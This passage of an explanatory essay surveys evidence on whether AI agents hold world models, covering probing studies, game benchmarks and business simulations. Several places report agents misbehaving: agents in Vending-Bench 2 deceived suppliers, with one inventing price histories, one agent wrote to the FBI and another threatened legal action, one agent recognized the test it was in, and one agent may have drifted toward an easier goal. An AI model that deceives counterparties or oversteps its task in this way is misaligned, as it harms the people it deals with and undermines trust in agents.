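In a later summary of Sutton's position, Patel mentions the argument that a language model trained on text from 1900 wouldn't come up with relativity. That may well be true, but almost none of the physicists alive in 1900 came up with it either, even though they could predict the results of their actions. Another point in the summary, that language models don't learn on the job, matters more for the doctoral agent. RWML changes the network only during training. If the agent's supervisor became stricter in the third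 year, the agent could record this in its notes and take it into account, but its network would stay the same until someone trained it again.

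## What probes find inside networks trained without a world model

The many-goals theorem lets us recover a world model from an agent's choices, but only if the agent is competent at a long list of carefully varied goals. Most networks don't meet that condition, so researchers look at their internal activity instead.

### Reading and altering a network's activity

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether the doctoral agent tracks its supervisor's mood. The investigator records the activations at several thousand moments, labels each moment "annoyed" or "not annoyed", and trains a probe to predict the label from the activations.

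A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activations. A nonlinear probe has an extra layer, so it can do more of the calculation itself. As *General agents contain world models* points out, this can make it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each. For example, the activations might contain only a copy of the supervisor's emails, from which the probe computes her mood. Investigators therefore train the same kind of probe on an untrained network or on the raw input, and count only the improvement over that baseline.

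Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. The agent might encode it as a by-product of reading emails and never use it. To test whether the agent uses it, the investigator alters the activations until the probe's output changes from "annoyed" to "not annoyed". If the agent then sends a draft that it would otherwise have held back, the information affects its behavior.

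### An Othello board

The best-known use of this method is in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), by Li, Hopkins and colleagues. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, two players place discs on an 8×8 board and flip any opposing discs they trap. The network received only the names of squares, such as "E3", and was not given the board or the rules.

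On new games, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. The table gives the lowest error rate across all layers.

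| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe did much better on the trained networks than on the untrained one, so its accuracy depended partly on what the networks had learned. The linear probe did poorly partly because of what it was trained to predict. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a linear representation of the board that records whether the disc on a square belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A probe can evidently miss information when the investigator describes that information in the wrong terms.

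For the second step, Li and colleagues chose a board $B'$ that differed from the real one in a single square. They repeatedly adjusted the activations $x$ to make the probe's answer closer to $B'$:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x},$$

where $p(x)$ is the probe's answer, $\mathcal{L}$ is its distance from $B'$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of each adjustment. They had to do this in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original board.

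They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two lists differed by an average of 2.68 moves without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards can't have appeared in the training games, so the network must have used something like a board to choose its predictions.

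However, a board records the present state. To keep it up to date, the network has to work out which discs each past move flipped, which means it can apply the rules to moves already made. Li and colleagues did not test whether it also predicts the board that would follow a move not yet made. The network doesn't need to do this, since it is trained only to name a legal move.

There is some evidence that similar networks predict future states. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which Jin and Rinard trained a transformer on programs for a simple grid world. Linear probes recovered both the current and future states of a running program.

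### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Sokoban is a better test of planning because a bad move can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls, and can't pull a box out of a corner. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues examined an agent that had learned the game by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million moves. Its network has three layers arranged like the board, each with 32 numbers for every square, and runs through all three layers three times before each move.

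Bush and colleagues used linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. Because the answers depended on future moves, the researchers had to wait for each game to play out before they could label the data. Each probe had only 160 parameters, far too few to solve the puzzle itself, yet the probes did much better than ones that received the visible board instead of the activations.

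The probes' answers, drawn as arrows on the board, mostly joined up into routes from boxes to targets. The agent extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. It sometimes began with a direct route, found it blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the routes became more accurate as it kept computing.

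To test whether the routes guided the agent, the researchers built levels with a short solution and a long one. They altered the activations to mark the short route as "never" and to point the agent or a box along the long route. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size using probes with random weights.

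| Layer altered | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results for random probes varied a lot (by more than 30 percentage points for the agent's route), but the trained probes were clearly better at steering the agent. This is good evidence that an agent can learn to plan without an explicit world model. The lack of a separate predictor therefore isn't enough to support LeCun's claim that language-model agents have no way to imagine the effects of their actions.

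The routes show what will happen if the agent carries on with its plan, but not what would happen after an arbitrary action, so they are not a complete transition function. The agent must still have some information about the effects of other actions to reject blocked routes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes the mechanism that extends plans in a similar Sokoban network.

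Sokoban is also an easy place to find such a plan because the rules never change, the agent sees the whole board, and its network has the same layout as the grid. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a more ordinary network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

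A network can pass the usual tests and still have a poor world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each example gave a starting point and a destination, then a list of turns such as "north" and "east". The network had to learn a street map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets from these lists alone.

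The network seemed to succeed, since nearly every next turn it predicted was legal and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. A network that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest routes gave the shortest possible route between new pairs of points 97% of the time.

Making legal moves is weak evidence that a network has a world model, as the paper shows with a simplified version of Connect Four. The board has seven columns that can each hold 1,000 discs, and a player may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, even though it keeps no record of the board. Two different boards may also allow the same next moves, with differences in which moves are legal appearing only many moves later.

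Vafa and colleagues therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes reach the same intersection with the same destination, the network should allow the same turns afterwards. The compression score measures this, and is 1 if the network always does so. If two routes lead to different situations, some sequence of turns must be legal after one route and illegal after the other. The distinction score used below is the share of the shortest such sequences that the network correctly accepts after one route and rejects after the other.

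They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination. The table shows results for three kinds of training data. The "noisy" routes were the shortest ones after random changes to street lengths.

| Training routes | Probe finds intersection | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 50% replaced |
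|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of such routes would include at least one. A fall from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that the network usually failed after a forced detour.

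Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by each network's generated routes. The maps included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. Occasional errors in the routes can't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to real routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

The impossible map shown in the main paper comes from the network trained on random walks, which handled detours best, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a network fragile. Random walks include many turns that no sensible driver would take, so the training data showed which moves were possible after a strange turn. This network was also larger and had about 31 times as many training routes as the shortest-route network, so the variety of its routes may not explain all of its advantage.

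The test was harsh in one respect, because the networks received no street signs or other observations on the way and had to work out their position from the turns alone. An agent pursuing a doctorate can get observations as it works, for example by checking its email. Observations would help an agent that had lost track of its position, but not one that didn't know which streets lead to its destination.

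### Planetary orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts planets' positions has learned why the planets move as they do. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the next position almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999 (1 means the predictions explain all the variation).

They then used an inductive bias probe, which examines how a network learns new tasks instead of reading its activations. A planet's next position depends on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers created 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on this state, trained the network further on each one, and looked at its answers for new orbits. A network that used the state should treat orbits in similar states alike and orbits in different states differently,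 but this network often did the reverse.

They also trained it to predict gravitational force, which Newton's law gives as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Its predictions were poor. When a program searched for formulas that fitted them, it found a different one for each sample of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance at all. A learner that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

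If a world model is defined as a learned predictor, the network still had a good model of familiar orbits, but it lacked a general account of forces that it could apply to a new task. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it had learned separate rules of thumb for each task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the failure partly to how the network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, in a simpler simulation with one planet and a fixed sun, and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up.

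The result depended on how many past positions the network received. With the last 100, linear probes recovered the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly ($R^2$ about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The paper's title comes from the history of astronomy, in which Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Isaac Newton explained them by forces.

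The version that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. But if a passing star knocked the planet into a new orbit, most of the 100 positions this version used would come from the old orbit and mislead it. A network that calculated forces from the last two positions could adjust almost at once. Liu and colleagues also expect only the force-based kind to generalize to very unfamiliar cases, though they call this speculation. Accurate long-range forecasts under normal conditions are therefore a poor guide to how a network will perform when conditions change.

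### From board games to language

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, argues in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025) that we can learn little about language models from the Othello result. A list of moves fully determines an Othello board, but we have no reason to think a description in words fully determines the physical world. People can also play Othello with pen and paper, but they can't do physical tasks such as washing dishes that way. Spiegel thinks language models succeed mainly by memorizing very abstract rules about how symbols behave.

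*From Tokens to States* (2026) argues that large language models have internal models too. It cites one study that found linear representations of geographical space and calendar time in Llama-2, a 2023 language model, and another that found that activations at the end of a prompt encode features of the whole upcoming response. These findings suggest that language models learn more than grammar. But knowing where Paris is doesn't let an agent predict what will happen if it misses the train there, and the second study concerns what the language model will write, not what will happen in the world as a result.

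Spiegel is right about incomplete descriptions, but an agent doesn't need a complete model of the physical world. To decide whether to resubmit a paper, it needs to predict the editor's reply, and it could learn a lot about that from thousands of accounts of peer review. Text is probably less useful for learning how to steady a pipette.

He also cites an analysis that found rough rules inside the Othello network, such as one that treats square B4 as empty if B4 hasn't appeared in the list before A4. These rules fail in some games. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' findings, since a network can use many imperfect rules to work out a board and then choose a move from it, but the board will be wrong in positions where the rules fail.

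Vafa and colleagues' two papers also differ on Othello. In the 2024 paper, the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, and played almost perfectly after detours. The one trained on championship games did badly on both measures and failed as soon as detours were introduced. In the 2025 paper, newly trained networks made little use of the board when they learned new tasks. One that was then trained to draw the board often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right set of legal moves. The networks had kept the details that their original task depended on, much as the theory of agents with limited goals would predict.

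### Probes of language-model agents

An Othello network only has to output a legal move, while an agent has to reach a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids with walls. The agent was given the whole grid as text.

A nonlinear probe identified the contents of each square with about 70% to 76% accuracy. It located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average but was poor at finding walls. The agent's moves were the best available on the imprecise map decoded by the probe 82.5% of the time. The true grid predicted its moves slightly better, which is unsurprising since the agent can reread the grid in its prompt.

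Another probe tested whether the agent's plans could be read from its activations. It predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time when the activations came from after the agent had reasoned in words. When they came from before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves exactly only 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The earlier activations therefore contained some of the plan, but most of it was either absent or unreadable. An agent that reasons in words can also keep a plan in its written notes, where a probe of a few activations wouldn't find it.

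The evidence that this agent used its internal map is weaker than for Othello or Sokoban. Arghal and colleagues found that changing one layer's activations at the positions the probes had read did not affect the agent's moves. They could change the moves only by altering every layer at once, and they say the causal link remains an open question.

Longer tasks require an agent to remember what has already happened. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) looks for signs in the activations that an agent is about to need its memory. It limits its claims to prediction and does not say that these signals cause the agent's behaviour.

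*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests whether reward teaches a language model to track a hidden state. Before any further training, the models already tracked part of the state in short-horizon tasks. Even when researchers trained them directly to predict the state, they did worse as the horizon grew. After training with PPO, the model-free method behind OpenAI Five, probes could read about as much information about the state as before. In these tasks, at least, reward didn't teach the models to track the parts of the state they were missing.

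Probes on long tasks also need a control for task difficulty, because a probe that predicts early on that an agent will fail may only be detecting that the task is hard. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore compares different attempts at the same task. It also checks each probe against a simple predictor based only on how long the attempt has lasted.

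### Patchy models and long goals

The taxi network trained on shortest routes had a patchy world model that was accurate enough along familiar routes but unreliable elsewhere. An agent can complete a long task with such a model. For example, an agent pursuing a doctorate may never have to predict what happens when a supervisor resigns or a freezer full of samples fails, if the doctorate goes as most do.

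A longer task leaves more time for something unusual to happen, so a gap in the agent's model is more likely to matter over four years than over an afternoon, even if the agent can ask for help or an extension.

This is a problem for learning to earn a doctorate by imitating people who have done it. Records of successful doctorates resemble the shortest taxi routes, because they mostly show sensible choices that worked. Records of failed projects, or practice with actions an expert wouldn't take, could fill some of the gaps without an explicit world model.

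## Language-model agents in long games and simulated businesses

An agent with gaps in its world model can do well for a long time before it reaches a situation the model doesn't cover. Games and simulated businesses are useful for observing this because the software records every action and its result. Researchers now often use them to test general-purpose language models.

A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns about a particular game has to stay in the record it carries from one action to the next. The software that controls this record is called a scaffold, or harness. It carries out the model's actions, shows the model the results, and may provide tools, notes or summaries of earlier events.

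### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which the agent has to work out both the rules and the goal. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo command, and a command that selects a cell. Nothing moves until the agent acts. The prompt tells the model only that it is playing a game, that it should win, and how to reply (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

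An agent's only sign of success is reaching the next level. The games avoid words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so an agent can't rely much on what it has read. Random play rarely works. It wins the easy first level of one game about once in 355 attempts, and the designers generally limited it to one win in 10,000 attempts at a level. Most of the games take people only a few minutes.

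If a typical human tester finished a level in $h$ actions and the agent took $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that needs twice as many actions as the human therefore gets 25%. The foundation stops an agent once it has used five times as many actions as the human. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth a fifteenth of the total.

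When the foundation released the games in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among frontier models, at 0.50% in the paper's April revision. An agent that matched people on the first level of every game and then got stuck would score 6.7%, so 0.50% is equivalent to matching people on the first level of about one game in thirteen and scoring nothing elsewhere.

A much simpler program had already beaten the language models of its time on a preview of six games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes an agent that needs no training. It explores systematically, keeping a graph of the states it has reached, and it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels. The graph is a very narrow world model, because it can predict an action's result only if the agent has already tried that action in that state. But the games are deterministic,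 so one try is enough. The graph also records which actions the agent hasn't tried, which may have helped as much as the predictions.

### Where an agent keeps what it has learned

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the low score to the official scaffold, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. The scaffold also deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters.

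Bigio and Sanders reran the public games with two changes. The model kept its private reasoning, and when the record grew too long, the record was summarized instead of cut, a process called compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI doesn't report how much each change contributed. It estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI sells access to its models with these settings, so it had an interest in the result.

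The foundation's own tests of a newer OpenAI model found an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on games the foundation keeps private. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the scores at different levels of reasoning effort.

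| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Both columns come from the same network, so the difference must come from what the agent can carry from one action to the next. Astra's general ability to work out the rules of a strange game is in its network, but the rules of the particular game are in its running record. When the scaffold preserved that record, extra reasoning made almost no difference. When it preserved only the notes, more reasoning generally helped, probably because the model had to work out again what it had already understood. (The score with no reasoning at all doesn't fit this pattern.)

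Some of what Astra keeps looks very much like a world model. Its visible notes used a compact shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules of the game and unfinished plans. One line listed the planned order for extending and retracting several coloured mechanisms. But nobody outside OpenAI can read the private reasoning that the Provider Adapter preserves. The notes-only agent may have lost rules, its place in a plan, or both, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

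In a third scaffold, called PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to model the patrols. A fourth compared its predictions with what happened. Together these programs amount to an explicit world model, which the agent wrote in code during the game instead of training a network. The agent therefore clearly has a way to imagine the effects of its actions, which LeCun said language-model agents lack.

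With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, so it didn't win by trying everything. Winning in so few actions would be hard without predicting their results fairly well. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. They are also short, and an agent can learn what a key does by pressing it once, whereas an agent doing a doctorate may need months to learn what its supervisor wants.

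*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, distinguishes the length of a task from two things people often confuse with it, the amount of text a model can read at once and whether a system remembers anything between steps. The survey treats as an open question how much of an agent's ability on long tasks comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. The answer depends partly on what the scaffold supplies. A scaffold that researchers had designed around three of the public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. Retained reasoning is better evidence of what the model can learn, because it contains only what the model worked out for itself, whereas that scaffold contained its designers' ideas about how to play.

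### Pokémon

Pokémon takes much longer than any ARC-AGI-3 game. The player explores a region, trains a team of creatures, and must beat eight gym leaders and then a final series of opponents. Each gym leader awards a badge, but many hours can pass between badges.

In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in Pokémon Red. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue that May after 813 hours, and a second run took 406.5 hours. In August, GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. These figures aren't comparable, because a step can include several button presses and the hours include the model's thinking time.

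The scaffolds helped a lot. Gemini's scaffold read facts such as the player's position directly from the game's memory and kept a map of the places the player had visited. Gemini could also pass difficult routes and boulder puzzles to separate copies of itself that had special instructions.

Google's account of the runs includes a clear case of a wrong world model. In Pokémon Blue, thirsty guards block a road until the player brings them a drink from a vending machine. In a later remake, the player must instead bring them an item called Tea, which doesn't exist in Blue. Gemini's training data evidently included text about the remake, and the agent spent many hours looking for the Tea. Such mistakes lasted because they got into the agent's own goals and summaries, which it later reread and treated as correct.

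More recent models need less help. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed, one of the remakes, with a scaffold that showed it only the screen. All the Pokémon results depend partly on the large amount of text written about these games. Slay the Spire 2 is a better test of learning during play because it came out after GPT-5.6 Sol's training data ended. The model completed one of the game's randomized daily challenges, although it could have read about the first game in the series.

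### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives a language-model agent $500 and a simulated vending machine to run, and charges it $2 a day. The agent finds suppliers and orders goods by email, asks a second agent to stock the machine, and sets the prices. Each of these tasks is easy, but the agent has to keep doing them for months. Each morning it learns what it sold the day before, and its score is its net worth at the end.

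Feedback is therefore much more frequent than in a doctorate. The agent could see only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could save notes in three kinds of database. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, and most models used about 25 million tokens. The longest-running model operated for 222 simulated days.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for one person in a single five-hour session. It also detected that sales rose at weekends, which the person missed. But in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476.

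The worst runs usually began with the same small mistake. On the morning of the expected delivery date in a supplier's email, the agent acted as if the goods had arrived, but they often came later in the day. When the agent asked its assistant to stock the machine, the assistant reported an error, and the agent did not wait a few hours and check again. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared that the business had failed and was closing. When the daily fee kept coming out of its account, it reported a financial crime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action with one second's notice.

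Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full memory caused such failures. Across nine models, the average day on which the agent's 30,000-token memory filled had a correlation of only 0.167 with the average day on which it stopped making sales. Sonnet typically kept selling for 51 days after its memory filled, while Gemini 2.0 Pro typically stopped 86 days before its memory filled. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, did worse when they gave it more memory.

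This is good evidence that agents don't break down simply because they have too much to read. It is weaker evidence against forgetting as the cause, because once the 30,000 tokens are full, each new message pushes out an old one, and seven of the nine models stopped selling only after that point. But forgetting probably can't explain Sonnet's shortest run, which went wrong within about 18 simulated days, well before the agent's memory usually filled.

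Vending-Bench 2 extends the test to a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). GPT-6 Astra led the September 2026 leaderboard with an average of $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 (Andon Labs, *Vending-Bench 2*). In results published the same month, GPT-6 Sol came second to Astra with $14,428, while Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than the older Opus 5 (Andon Labs, *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026).

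The best agents can now keep a simple business going for a year, but they are far from running it well. The company estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, four times Astra's balance. The three models it tested in late September also deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5, for instance, invented price histories to use in negotiations. The benchmark scores only money, so it doesn't count this deception as a failure.

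新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report from November, describes a later result especially relevant to world models. Claude Fable 5.2 recognized the test and recalled from the original paper that the simulator gives every product a price elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It also suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, and the benchmark's description includes both.

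The agent therefore knew an unusual amount about how its environment worked, yet it came only twelfth. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. An agent can know that every product has a price elasticity without knowing what that elasticity is, and an agent that suspects traps everywhere may avoid profitable purchases.

### Running a software company for 500 days

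Several business simulations appeared in 2026, including ones for online shops and a supermarket. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is the most useful for the question of world models because it also measures how well agents predict. The agent runs a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with a million dollars and no customers. Its goal is to have as much cash as possible at the end, and it goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero.

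The agent acts by writing Python programs that can use 34 tools and query a database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can check its cash at any time, but a research project may take weeks to improve the product, and the effects of a bad decision may appear only when customers cancel. The agent never sees how satisfied its customers are or how much they would pay. Competitors improve and customers' tastes change during the simulation.

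At the start of each simulated week, the scaffold clears the record of everything the agent has done, leaving only the original instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. The agent has to write down any information it will need the next week or find it again in the database.

The table gives results for some of the sixteen models, which didn't include GPT-6 Astra. Each had three runs.

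| Agent | Final cash in best run | Bankruptcies | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.63 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.31 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.40 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 | 401 |
| Grok 4.20 | Bankrupt on day 59 | 3 of 3 | 36 |
| Fixed rules, no language model | $15.76 million | – | 500 |

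Only the first three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Ranking by the best run also overstates typical performance, since GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in both of its other runs. No model is close to the limit, which Chen and colleagues loosely estimate at $2.2 billion.

The strongest agents wrote their own predictive models. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by plan and length of subscription, and counted how many in each group had cancelled when their payment came due. In one group of long-standing customers, 20 of 680 (2.9%) had cancelled, while in another, 71.3% had. The agent used these rates, which are in effect estimates of part of the transition function, to forecast the following week's revenue.

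Fable 5 did something similar on day 469, projecting its cash to the end of the run under several assumptions about cancellations. Its central forecast was $12.60 million, and it finished with $12.63 million. The company already had $12.59 million when Fable 5 made the forecast, so not much was left to predict.

Every week, the researchers also asked each agent to forecast its cash four weeks ahead. Over the first four weeks, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which all went bankrupt in every run. The agents that predicted better also did better, but this compares only five models, and the two better forecasters are stronger at nearly everything, including programming. Good management may also have made their forecasts more accurate, since a steadily run company is easier to predict.

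The long horizon was only part of the difficulty. When the researchers shortened the simulation to 50 days, every model tested still finished below its starting cash, though some investments may need longer to pay off. Removing the competitors made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scaffold mattered here too. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse in Claude Code and Codex, their makers' own programming tools, where they took far fewer actions per simulated day. Chen and colleagues suspect that those tools' instructions focus too much on software engineering.

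### Why the runs fail

*AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, points out that it is hard to tell from final scores why an agent failed. The records of individual runs are more helpful, but one failure can have several causes. In Vending-Bench, for example, the agent predicted that goods would arrive earlier than they did, so its record of what was in storage was also wrong. It then failed to check the storage again, and finally gave up on selling snacks and wrote to the FBI.

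A failure that starts with a bad prediction doesn't always call for a better predictor. A better prediction would have prevented all of this, but so would checking the inventory again that afternoon. Brooks's advice to use the world as its own model suited this situation because checking was easy and nothing irreversible had happened.

The clearest evidence about losing track of the present state comes from ARC-AGI-3, because the experimenters removed part of the agent's record without changing its network. Even perfect knowledge of the rules wouldn't help an agent that had forgotten which switches it had moved. For an agent that works for years, a reliable record of the present state may help as much as a better predictor, and is probably easier to build.

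Gemini's search for the Tea was different because better record-keeping would not have corrected it. The agent had accurately recorded a false belief about the game. The instruction for the second run, to play as if new to the game and ignore what it had read, addressed this directly, but it is an odd remedy because an agent that ignores everything it has read also loses most of its useful knowledge.

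Poor exploration is easiest to see in the software company's advertising. Each group of customers responds best to one channel, and an agent can find out which only by trying several and comparing the results. Picking channels at random would put 20% of the money into the best one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 did better than that, but Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 did worse. They may have misread their results, or they may have tried too few channels, and an agent that never collects the right data will have a bad world model however well it learns from data.

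Drift from the goal can be hard to identify. Sonnet's letters to the FBI clearly had nothing to do with selling snacks. But when the software company ran into trouble, Opus 4.7 cut spending and protected its cash until the end, finishing its best run with $70,620. It may have swapped the goal of making money for the easier one of avoiding bankruptcy. It may also have judged, perhaps correctly, that it couldn't run the company well enough to risk more. Its actions fit both explanations. Similarly, we can't tell from an agent's bets whether it has an inaccurate model or a looser reading of its goal.

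Some agents also stop working without any crisis. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini didn't sell more. It seemed to get stuck, repeatedly waiting for the next day. Its environment had not become harder to predict, so a better world model would have helped only if the agent also had some reason to act on it.

### The fixed rules that beat every model

The best performer in the simulated software company was a rule-based agent that used no language model and made no forecasts. It kept its prices and product tier fixed, spent its advertising and targeted development money on a few groups of customers, and adjusted its capacity to recent usage. It finished with $15.76 million, more than any of the sixteen language models. An agent can therefore do fairly well at a 500-day goal in a changing and partly hidden environment without predicting anything while it acts.

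But Chen and colleagues wrote the rules knowing how the simulator worked, then tried different settings and kept the best. The language models had to start each company without that knowledge. Like Go-Explore, the researchers could practise in the environment itself, so the finished rules only had to contain the results of that practice.

None of these experiments varied only whether the agent had a model of its environment. The ARC-AGI-3 comparisons changed the agent's memory, and PRO-LONG gave it a general ability to run programs. In the software company, all the agents could write forecasting code, and the stronger ones chose to. An agent could also have an implicit world model without producing any visible forecasts.

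The simulated software company would suit the missing experiment because explicit rules generate nearly all its outcomes. Researchers could give the same language model no extra help, a predictor trained on records of earlier companies, or a perfect simulator to practise in, with equal computing time in each case. If the agent still went bankrupt with the perfect simulator, the cause would be its planning, its record-keeping or a failure to keep pursuing the goal.

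## Language-model agents on real work lasting hours to weeks

A simulated year can contain very little work. The person who played Vending-Bench needed only one five-hour session. The amount of human work agents can complete helps us judge how close they are to a doctorate, and the best-known measure of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### How METR measures a time horizon

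METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has AI agents attempt the same tasks several times each. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured by how long the task takes a human, at which METR expects the agent to succeed half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

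To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

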